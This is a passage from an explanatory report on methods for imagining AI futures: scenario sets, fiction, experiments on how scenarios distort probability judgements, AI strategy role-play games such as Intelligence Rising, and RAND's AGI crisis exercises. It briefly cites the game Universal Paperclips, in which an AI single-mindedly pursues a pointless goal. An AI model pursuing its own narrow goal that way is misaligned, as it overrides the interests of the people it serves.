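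They suggest writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for its surroundings, then combining each AI scenario with each setting. A hospital could cross the four OECD scenarios with three of its own, such as a staff shortage, a budget cut and a pandemic, to get 12 cases. The argument is conceptual, and nobody can check what an early bomb would have done. But the method takes little work for anyone who already has a set of AI scenarios, and it brings in people who know the hospital but not AI.

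### Taking material from fiction

Planners can also borrow ideas from novels and films. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live in underground cells and depend for everything on a machine they have forgotten how to repair. A planner can ignore the cells and keep the idea that people lose skills they no longer use. For the benefits agency, a new factor could be whether any staff can still decide a claim without AI.

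Avin gives four reasons why fiction misleads people about AI, and each suggests a way to correct for it.

- Authors need to entertain. Expensive films in particular have to please a broad audience, and slow or complicated changes rarely do. A planner can ask what the dull version of the story would be, such as a gradual rise in wrongly refused claims.
- Writers and film-makers tend to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm or a network. Replacing the robot with software that runs in many places at once often changes what could go wrong.
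- Some groups' stories get little attention. Science fiction has given marginalised writers a voice, but most of the audience goes to a few popular works. People who claim benefits might imagine an automated agency quite differently from a screenwriter.
- Nobody holds authors responsible for misleading people about the future. They answer to audiences and critics, who mostly judge other things. A planner who borrows an idea should therefore find separate evidence that it could happen.

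Avin adds that the harm may be limited, since experts who try to give serious guidance also predict badly. Some games make a single idea clear. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which shows how a highly capable system could pursue a pointless aim. Such a game can suggest a state for a factor, but its popularity is not evidence that the state is likely.

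### How scenario sets fail

Scenario writers sometimes believe in one scenario and write the others as foils to make it look sensible. The favourite tends to be longer and closer to current policy, and the plan under test works best in it. The foils have names like Chaos or Stagnation, and nobody involved would defend them. Sets that run from slow to fast have a milder version of this problem, because readers tend to take the middle scenario as the forecast. Asking a different person to argue for each scenario can expose a foil, since its advocate will soon run out of arguments.

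The people who use a set of scenarios can also narrow its range. Britain's health department took only three of the five scenarios from 2026 because it wanted to examine how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It extended those three into more extreme futures, but dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, so this exercise couldn't show which of its plans depended on AI continuing to improve.

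The factors in the 2023 British set move together, a fault that is easiest to see in the office's own scores. The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a high score for access means that AI is widely available.

| Scenario, 2023 | Access | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 |
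| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 |

AI is unsafe in both scenarios with open access and fairly safe in all three with restricted access. An official who used the set to test limits on open models would probably conclude that they work, but that result was built into the scenarios. Open access may make AI less safe because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they can download, but it may also make AI safer because outside researchers can inspect the model for faults. The set needed at least one scenario in which AI is safe with open access or unsafe with restricted access.

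The 2026 set has a scenario, Take-Off, that combines restricted access with a safety score of 1. It succeeds Knife's Edge. But the office also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, so no scenario now combines the most powerful AI with open access. That omission is strange, because the same report puts open models only about three months behind closed ones.

Advances in AI can make a scenario set outdated within a year, usually starting with the scenarios that assume the least capable AI. At the low end of the 2023 set's capability scale, AI in 2030 could only respond to requests under human supervision. By 2026, companies were selling systems that carried out long tasks largely on their own. The office renamed "AI Disappoints" as "Slow Burn" because AI was unlikely to prove a complete disappointment.

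The new set is becoming outdated in the same way. In Slow Burn, its slowest path, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Five months after the set came out, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Other parts of Slow Burn have held up better, including its assumption that AI will still need people for strategy, negotiation and sensitive decisions.

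Before using a set of scenarios, a planner can compare the least capable AI in it with current systems. If current systems already match it, the set no longer contains a future with slow AI progress, and the states need rewriting before anyone tests a plan against them. The factors usually last longer. The office kept nearly all of its 2023 factors but rewrote every scenario.

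## Checking whether scenarios improve judgement or distort it

Reading a varied set of scenarios may not lead people to take more futures seriously or to judge those futures well. Researchers have tested for both effects in students, forecasters and executives. In some experiments, scenarios made people less sure that outcomes would fall within a narrow range, while in others they made unlikely events seem probable.

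### Tests on students

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If they give 90% ranges for next year's sales, the true figure should fall outside about one range in ten, but it falls outside much more often. Scenario planners hope that imagining several futures will widen these ranges.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker described two experiments on how scenarios affect judgement. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that MBA students chose business issues they knew about, gave ranges for figures such as profit margin or market share, and then gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the questions for longer.

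In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none, and then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

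The two results are compatible because a person can give a wider range and still feel surer of the figure in the middle. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios also affected how uncertain people were about the possible values. Asking participants how confident they feel after a workshop is therefore a poor way to find out whether their ranges have changed.

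A later experiment found no widening. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from charts of the previous 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the charts by adding random variation to a demand of 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. About a third of the students saw only the charts. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

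Students with scenarios missed the best forecast by about 24 units on average, compared with 17 for students without them. The students also estimated how likely demand was to fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used this to work out how much variation each student expected. Of 408 answers, 402 implied too little variation, and the scenarios made no significant difference to this.

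Goodwin and colleagues think the students believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand and discounted the other. High demand that week made the best case look right, although the high figure was only chance. Someone who reads a set of AI scenarios just after an impressive new model comes out might likewise believe the fastest one and discount the rest.

Showing people contrasting scenarios can also backfire. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people worked out what one scenario implied, and some of them had also seen a scenario describing the opposite future. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the scenario they worked through, and were more confident.

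The most favourable student experiment tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, not whether it leads people to consider more futures. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when someone words the same facts differently. For example, a project with a 70% chance of success can sound better than one with a 30% chance of failure. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

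### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement (Schoemaker's, Kuhn and Sniezek's, and Meissner and Wulf's), and all three used students. So they ran workshops at three US transport agencies, with participants who included company owners, logistics executives and government planners. The participants judged investments the agencies were actually considering, such as highways, rail lines and ports.

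Each expert first filled in a questionnaire about which investments the agency should make over the next 30 years. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. The experts spent a morning on their own scenario and answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon they heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios and answered it a third time.

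In the first workshop, 55% of judgements had changed by the end of the day, and in the second, 69% had. The scenarios barely affected average confidence, which went from 81.1% to 81.4% in the second workshop.

The morning session also distorted the experts' judgement. In the second workshop, they changed 288 of 404 judgements after studying a single scenario, and 47% of the changes favoured the investment. The share was 63% for investments their group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. The questionnaire asked about the real agency's investments, not about what to do if the scenario came true. The experts had learned nothing that made their assigned scenario more likely than the others, yet it influenced what they recommended. This is a good reason not to give an official only one AI scenario to read.

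The third workshop provides the best evidence that scenarios change plans. In it, 27 experts chose one of four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, the least flexible strategy's share of answers fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

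Keeping options open is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the workshops don't establish that scenarios encourage it. None of them had a control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also described how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent opinions would be.

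### Why a story seems likelier than its ending

Imagining an event can make people expect it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better season record.

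Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. He suggests that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

Detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely. A flood caused by an earthquake is one kind of flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. Psychologists call it a conjunction error when someone rates a combination of events as more likely than one of the events alone.

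Tversky and Kahneman (1983) looked for this error in forecasts in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In 1982 they asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul and 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. Most of the conference participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group judged an event alone, and the other half judged the same event together with a possible cause.

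| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Event alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Californian earthquake | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

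One group of forecasters gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that another group gave the break alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so the forecasters could not have taken "a diplomatic break" to mean "a break without an invasion" by comparing the two.

Much of this error seems to come from a plausible causal link between the events. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29% made the error. Scenario writers try to link events causally, so a well-written scenario may be especially likely to seem more probable than it is.

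The lower estimate may sometimes be the mistaken one. Some forecasters who judged the diplomatic break alone may have forgotten that the Soviet Union could invade Poland. If so, their estimates were too low, and the longer version reminded the other group of a real danger. The experiment shows that the two estimates can't both be right, but not which one to correct.

### Ten plausible steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely if all the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

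0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

A reader will find each step in a scenario plausible, but the story as a whole will probably not happen. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a 35% chance. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step has to be about 93% likely. *AI 2027* has many such steps, and it describes its dates as uncertain.

Each step's probability in this calculation must be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened, because one event often makes the next more likely. Multiplying estimates that ignore the earlier steps can therefore make a story look less likely than it is.

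The low probability applies to the whole sequence, not to its ending. If five mutually exclusive stories each had an 11% chance and all led to the same ending, together they would give that ending a 55% chance. Someone who wants to know how likely an ending is should therefore also estimate it directly and look for other ways it could happen.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on the political experts in his long-running study and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec's separatists were seeking independence, and another was about Japan's economy.

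Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the Canadian exercise. Experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many more specific ones, combining different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average. Each detailed path seemed possible when the experts considered it, so they gave it some probability without taking enough away from the others.

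The effect was strongest in the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, were more likely to dismiss unfamiliar possibilities. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, so the exercise did the most harm to those who started with the best judgement. Econlib (2006) adds that the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the subject. LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that the effect was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

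Scaling the probabilities back to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it doesn't. After the exercise, the expert's probabilities for the different ways of breaking up add up to 68%, and those for the ways of staying together add up to 90%, for a total of 158%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives 43% and 57%, so the expert's estimate of the chance of a break-up has more than doubled, although the expert has learned no facts. Canada stayed together, so the expert's Brier score (lower is better) would worsen from 0.04 to 0.19.

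Something similar happened to Tetlock's foxes when they had to make their probabilities add up to one. They didn't return to their original figures, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. LeCompte calls the evidence for this loss of accuracy limited. He also reports that exercises about the past helped experts remember their earlier predictions more accurately.

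People in a typical scenario workshop can overestimate the probability of each future they imagine without anyone noticing. The workshop doesn't ask them to write down dozens of probabilities, so nobody sees a total like 158%.

### How one exercise can do both

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help because they use one bias to counteract another. People are usually too sure that the future will fall within a narrow range. A vivid story makes something outside that range seem more likely than it should, so they widen the range. On this account, the widening in Schoemaker's experiments and the inflated totals in Tetlock's have the same cause. Tetlock's experts did take more futures seriously, which is what scenario planners want, but their judgements became less accurate.

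Whether a scenario improves people's judgement depends on the error they started with. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad, so a vivid story about an AI mathematician would probably have improved their forecast. But they were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen, and a vivid story about that would have made their forecast worse. A scenario can be equally persuasive in both cases, so a change in people's estimates is not evidence that the new estimates are better.

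Scenarios may also have the least influence on the people who need them most. Tetlock's hedgehogs hardly changed their judgements. In Phadnis and colleagues' second workshop, experts who were completely certain of a judgement changed it 37% of the time after studying one scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because someone already certain can't become more certain.

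The safest approach is to use scenarios to find possibilities and a separate method to estimate how likely they are. Tetlock later co-wrote *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), which similarly recommends creating plausible futures and then making probability judgements about them.

### A check for any group

None of these experiments used scenarios about AI. The participants judged product demand, ports, floods and Canadian politics, and AI scenarios could have stronger or weaker effects. An organisation that runs an AI scenario workshop can measure the effect on its own staff with two short questionnaires:

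1. Before the workshop, each person answers alone. They give a 90% range for one or two quantities, a probability for each outcome on a fixed list, and the plan they would choose. The outcomes must exclude each other and cover every case. Each should have its own page, because people who see the whole list at once will make the numbers add up.
2. After the workshop, everyone answers the same questions again without looking at their first answers.
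3. Each person lists the possibilities they had not considered before, and names anything in the plan that they would change because of each one.
4. The organisers keep both sets of answers and score them once the outcomes are known.

People should fill in the first questionnaire before they receive any briefing papers, because the papers could shift their answers. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies of managers, executives and postgraduate students in which one-sided but real views of the business environment dramatically changed how participants saw the future and what scenarios they wrote.

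An official at a benefits agency might give these invented answers about the share of claims that AI will decide without a human in 2035:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for the share | 20–75% | 10–95% |
| Chance that it is under 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Chance that it is 25–75% | 65% | 60% |
| Chance that it is over 75% | 5% | 45% |
| Total of the three chances | 100% | 140% |
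| New possibilities listed | – | 9 |
| New possibilities that changed the plan | – | 1 |

The range has widened, which is an improvement if the old one was too narrow. A wider range isn't always better, since a range of 0–100% always contains the true figure but gives no information. With enough scored answers, the organisers can check whether about nine in ten of the later ranges contained the true figure, and whether the earlier ranges did as well.

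Because the new probabilities add up to 140%, the official should not use them yet. Scaling them down to total 100% would still leave a 32% chance that AI decides more than 75% of claims, over six times the original figure. The official should ask what fact justifies the increase. A higher figure may be reasonable if the workshop brought up a similar agency that had automated most of its claims, but if it only made that outcome easier to picture, the official should stay close to 5%.

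Training may help. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes how the Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers less than an hour of training a year, in either probability or scenario development. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins considers the programme a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement, though that doesn't show how much the scenario training contributed.

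The last row of the table is the most direct test of whether the workshop was useful. A group can easily list nine new possibilities, but most won't change what the agency does. The one that changed its plans might be a surge in appeals, which led the official to add training for appeals staff. That change can be worth making even if nobody knows whether the chance of a surge is 5% or 30%, provided the training costs little compared with the harm from unanswered appeals.

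A large organisation can also randomly assign half of its participants to discuss an ordinary report on AI instead of the scenarios, for the same amount of time. If their ranges and plans change as much as the other half's, the scenarios probably added little.

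## Running a role-play of AI futures

Someone writing a scenario about rivalry between the US and China has to choose both countries' moves, and can easily make one side do whatever suits the plot. In a role-play, different people make those choices. They want different things and don't know each other's plans, so the game can end in a future that none of them would have written alone.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier research to list five conditions that favour role-play: the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties, their options are unclear, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes are likely, and the parties are in conflict. Role-play is therefore better suited to exploring a race to build powerful AI, which meets all five conditions, than to predicting a benchmark score six months from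 now, which meets hardly any.

### From free play to fixed rules

In 2017 Shahar Avin took part in a three-person role-play about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His own research centre, CSER, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the role-play "did not end well". He and colleagues then developed a game, later named Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as free play. Players chose roles, from presidents to campaigners, and could try anything, and a facilitator decided what happened.

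In one such game, three players were the presidents of the US, China and the EU. By 2035 unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because of a universal basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had developed AGI, and sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

Free play covered many futures, but the games differed so much that the designers struggled to find patterns. In 2019 they wrote a structured tabletop version, and an online version followed in 2020.

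### How a game works

There are usually four teams: the US and Chinese governments, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game typically has 4 to 12 players and lasts about four hours. Each round represents two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world, and the teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. It can use military, diplomatic or cyber power, or spend money. One action may be secret.
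3. Each team assigns its AI researchers to projects.
4. The facilitator works out the results, often with dice, and announces them. Teams learn the results of secret actions privately.

Technology advances along a tree, a chart showing which discoveries must come before others. Early discoveries let a team develop products that earn money, or capabilities such as automated propaganda. Some also cause harms that players can try to reduce. The most advanced technologies on the tree are AGI and a collection of specialised AI services that would be just as transformative.

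In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it assigned to a project. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, count a 5 or 6 as a success. If one success is enough, the chance of a breakthrough is:

chance = 1 − (2/3)^(number of dice)

That gives 33% with one die, 70% with three and 91% with six, so hiring a rival's researchers can be very valuable.

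The facilitator still decides a lot, such as whether the US government can take over a company or how safe an advanced AI system is. The final outcome typically depends on a dice roll, even if the teams have spent years preparing for AGI.

In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what happened in secret. Players judge how well they served their role's goals, discuss what surprised them and record any disagreements with the facilitator's decisions. The facilitator also tells them that the game assumes fast progress in AI. Avin and his co-designers consider the debrief crucial, partly because it challenges the facilitator's biases.

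### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. They collected and combined the judgements of the game's three senior facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, through a procedure called structured elicitation.

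A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not run any of the games. He gave each facilitator a summary of the notes on their own games. The facilitators then separately listed what policymakers needed to know, what kept happening in the games, and how running them had changed their views. Finally, Saeri led a session in which they grouped their answers.

Their main patterns were:

- When research was public, technology companies almost always raced each other. They often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves until late in the game.
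- Governments reacted slowly. Some were still dealing with misinformation when companies were already automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing AGI.
- Espionage and deception were common, and cyberattacks were often decisive late in the game.
- In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI first.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly, and teams often broke such agreements.
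- Good endings almost always required cooperation between rivals. A pause to check safety before anyone built AGI often helped.

They recommend that leaders plan for rapid change, and that countries and companies make binding agreements with technical ways to verify compliance. Governments should consider whether strict rules are needed even before scientists agree about the danger, and should examine early on how they could nationalise AI companies, so that they don't have to improvise in a crisis.

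### How much the rules decide

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) presented the project as validating growing alarm about runaway competition in AI. The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group. Nobody ran similar games under different rules, or with facilitators who had not helped to design them, to see whether the same patterns appeared. Several of the patterns could come from the rules:

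- **Racing.** According to the slides, a team wins by safely developing AGI or the equivalent services, or by keeping a large enough lead in money or one kind of power for a full turn. All the teams can lose together, but the slides give no way for them to win together. Each team must also use all its researchers every round, although it can assign them to safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.
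- **Nationalisation.** They report that China can take over its AI companies more easily than the US can, and that this often gives China an advantage. But facilitators made the US team pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or legal challenges.
- **Broken agreements.** After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply, and usually at least one says no. If each of four teams independently had a 25% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 1 − 0.75^4 = 68% of games. The pattern is therefore compatible with most teams keeping their word.

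The incentives that the rules give players may well be realistic. If so, the games are useful for exploring what those incentives could lead to, but they are not further evidence that companies and governments have them.

Other patterns depend less on the rules. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. In almost every game, at least one team promoted AI safety. This could reflect who was playing, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expertise in AI or its governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

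The authors acknowledge most of these problems, including that the same three people designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the study, and so may have pushed its stories in particular directions. The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and had regularly shared lessons with each other, so their views were not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. Facilitators filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the study depends on memory. The authors would like other teams to build and run their own games and compare the results.

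A stronger test would change one rule at a time. For example, ten groups could play the standard game while ten similar groups played a version in which all the teams could win together. If companies raced just as often in both versions, the winning conditions would be a less likely explanation for the racing.

The game's effect on its players is also uncertain. CSER lists making radically transformative AI "feel more plausible" as one of the game's purposes. The facilitators saw large changes in players' beliefs, but they describe these as impressions and planned to publish surveys and interviews separately. As with scenarios, surveys could show that beliefs changed, but not that they became more accurate. Someone who leaves the game expecting AGI sooner may have absorbed the designers' assumption of fast progress.

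In this case, the assumption may have been a good one. The designers had AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and by 2024 they thought that pace had proved surprisingly accurate. But they had chosen the pace to make players think, and had not published it as a forecast that anyone could score.

### Whether role-players can predict decisions

Some researchers make the separate claim that role-play can predict what people in a conflict will decide. The main evidence comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who was not involved in the study of 95 AI predictions.

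*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute and a fight over revenue between American football players and team owners. Participants read a description of a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. One group used their own judgement, and another consisted of experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. A third group acted out the conflict in the roles of the parties, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

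Two later studies used more conflicts. The table shows how often each kind of forecast was correct.

| Study | Conflicts | Role-players | Game theorists | Other people, without role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 2002 | 6 | 64% | 37% | 28% |
| Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* | 8 | 62% | 31% | 32% |
| Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking* | 9 | 60% | – | 31% (experts), 33% (students) |

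In the 2011 study, the experts were postgraduate students at a naval school. They and the other students had to think about how each party would see the conflict, which is common advice for negotiators. Both groups did little better than the 28% accuracy expected from guessing. Acting out the conflict seems to help more than imagining the other side's view.

Experience didn't help people who judged without role-play either. Management Issues' *In a crisis ignore the experts* reports that experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. With only about fifty forecasts in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

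Green also describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a new market opened. The executives ignored the results because they contradicted their beliefs about the market. A manager later said that events had unfolded as they did in the role-play. This is one person's recollection, and companies have less reason to talk about role-plays that turned out to be wrong.

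There are several reasons to be cautious about the experiments.

- They contain many forecasts but few conflicts. In the first study, 158 role-play forecasts covered only six conflicts, and groups acting out the same one may succeed or fail for the same reason. The second study reused five conflicts from earlier research, so it was only partly a new test.
- The choice of conflicts could have put game theorists at a disadvantage. Green tested this by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists prefer, as *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* explains. They did better than before, but over all eight conflicts they were no more accurate than students using their own judgement.
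- Role-play may help only when the parties interact. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, reports that where they did, role-players were right 61% of the time and game theorists 28%. *Role Play Works* counts five such conflicts among the six. If each conflict counts equally, both groups must have been right about 80% of the time on the sixth.
- Role-play needs more people. In the first study, 933 people produced the 158 role-play forecasts, about six people for each. A fairer comparison would include groups of six who discussed the conflict without taking roles.

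Armstrong argued that biases in Green's design had favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. His view is not independent, since he worked with Green and had promoted role-play as a forecasting method.

### From pay disputes to AI

Green's participants had to predict one decision in an existing dispute between a few parties. Players of Intelligence Rising make many open-ended decisions over a decade or more of game time, and each decision depends on the ones before it. Even if role-players could predict each round's main decision 60% of the time, they would get five rounds in a row right only about 8% of the time (0.6^5).

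Much of AI's future also depends on whether research succeeds, which people can't settle by negotiating. The game decides this with dice, so it provides no evidence about when AGI will arrive. The choice of teams may also be wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that they focused on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups were producing the best AI systems.

Role-play is more promising for narrower conflicts about AI. For instance, a benefits agency might want to know how its staff union will respond to a plan to let AI decide routine claims. It could test this in an afternoon:

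1. Write a two-page description of the dispute and list the possible outcomes, such as acceptance, a deal with job guarantees, or a strike.
2. Recruit ten groups of five people, and assign roles as managers, union leaders and a minister's adviser.
3. Let each group negotiate separately until it reaches an outcome.
4. Count the outcomes, record a forecast, and score it once the real dispute ends.

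If six of ten groups agree on job guarantees, the agency could start from a 60% chance of that outcome, although nobody has shown that such shares are calibrated. The agency wouldn't need to recruit real union leaders, since Green's role-players were students.

### Newer exercises and AI players

Gruetzemacher told Axios that a full game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three, and that attempts to make it shorter had failed. People playing online tended to lose interest or answer emails.

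Other groups have tried different formats, including RAND's Day After AGI exercises. In The Endgame, about 40 people play AI companies, investors and governments over three rounds. One participant, writing in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, found the idea extremely interesting but the game too lightweight and underdeveloped. *AGI development role playing game* describes a home-made version of Intelligence Rising that needs only one to three organisers for 8 to 20 players. These accounts can help someone design a game, but they don't test whether playing one improves judgement.

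Language models can now take some of the roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes software that uses them as assistants, allies or opponents in open-ended war games. If models played every role, researchers could run hundreds of games and change one rule at a time, which would be too expensive with people. But the results would show how language models behave, and governments or companies might act differently.

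The referee can also make mistakes. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes another simulation, in which older models made arithmetic errors when enforcing limits on players' resources. Newer models fixed this, but each game lasted only three turns, so the paper makes only limited claims.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI as a series of strategic interactions between the US and China. Green's results are a reason not to treat such a model as a forecast. But he tested only accuracy, and a formal model can still help people see which assumptions make racing or cooperation attractive.

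### Workshops without roles

In a participatory workshop, people usually speak for themselves. The organisers bring together AI developers, officials and people a decision will affect, such as benefit claimants, to discuss which futures they want and what could go wrong. Claimants may know about problems that developers would miss, and a policy can gain legitimacy if they help shape it.

These workshops take a lot of time and money for their size. Thirty people meeting for two days use 60 working days, not counting recruitment, travel and facilitators. Some participants will also need to learn how AI works first. A full-scale war game can take even more, since it may last several days and require months or over a year of planning.

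Group pressure can also narrow the discussion. Junior staff may not want to contradict a manager, and everyone may stick to ideas that seem politically feasible. Avin and colleagues cite research by Richard Duke and Jac Geurts, who found that role-play can reduce this problem in political settings. This is probably because a role gives people permission to disagree. An official playing a hostile journalist, for example, can attack the minister's plan without seeming disloyal. Workshop organisers can use the same idea by assigning someone to argue against the favoured option. They can also ask everyone to write down their ideas before the discussion, then read them out without names, much as in a Delphi study.

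## Agreeing on words and measures for discussing AI's future

People often come to a workshop or role-play with different ideas of what they are discussing. Avin claims that futures tools can help by creating common languages and models. That could mean an agreed definition, an agreed measure or an agreed map of what people disagree about.

Suppose two managers at a benefits agency argue about whether AI will have "taken over" claims by 2035.

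- A definition fixes what the words mean, for example that no member of staff sees a claim before the agency pays or refuses it.
- A measure tells them how far this has gone, such as the share of claims in an annual audit that AI decided in this way.
- A map of the disagreement records why they expect different results. Perhaps one thinks the courts will insist on a human decision and the other doesn't.

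The managers could agree on the definition and the measure and still give forecasts 40 points apart. They would then see from the map that they should look at court rulings instead of arguing about the technology.

### When advice depends on a definition

RAND's Day After AGI exercises illustrate what can happen without a common definition. Girven, whose team runs them, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios by October 2025. Each run is a two-hour discussion. According to *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on its Robot Insurgency scenario, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of the president's most senior advisers. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend one to the president.

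*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company asks the government for support because its system has passed a threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

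The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. For example, someone who takes AGI to mean a system that can do most office work might expect years of gradual adoption. Someone who takes it to mean a system that can automate AI research might expect the country that gets there second to fall far behind within months. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

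RAND did not assign the definitions, so the exercises can't show that the definitions caused the advice. A player who already favoured aggressive action may have chosen a definition that justified it. RAND could test this by giving half the groups one written definition and the other half a different one.

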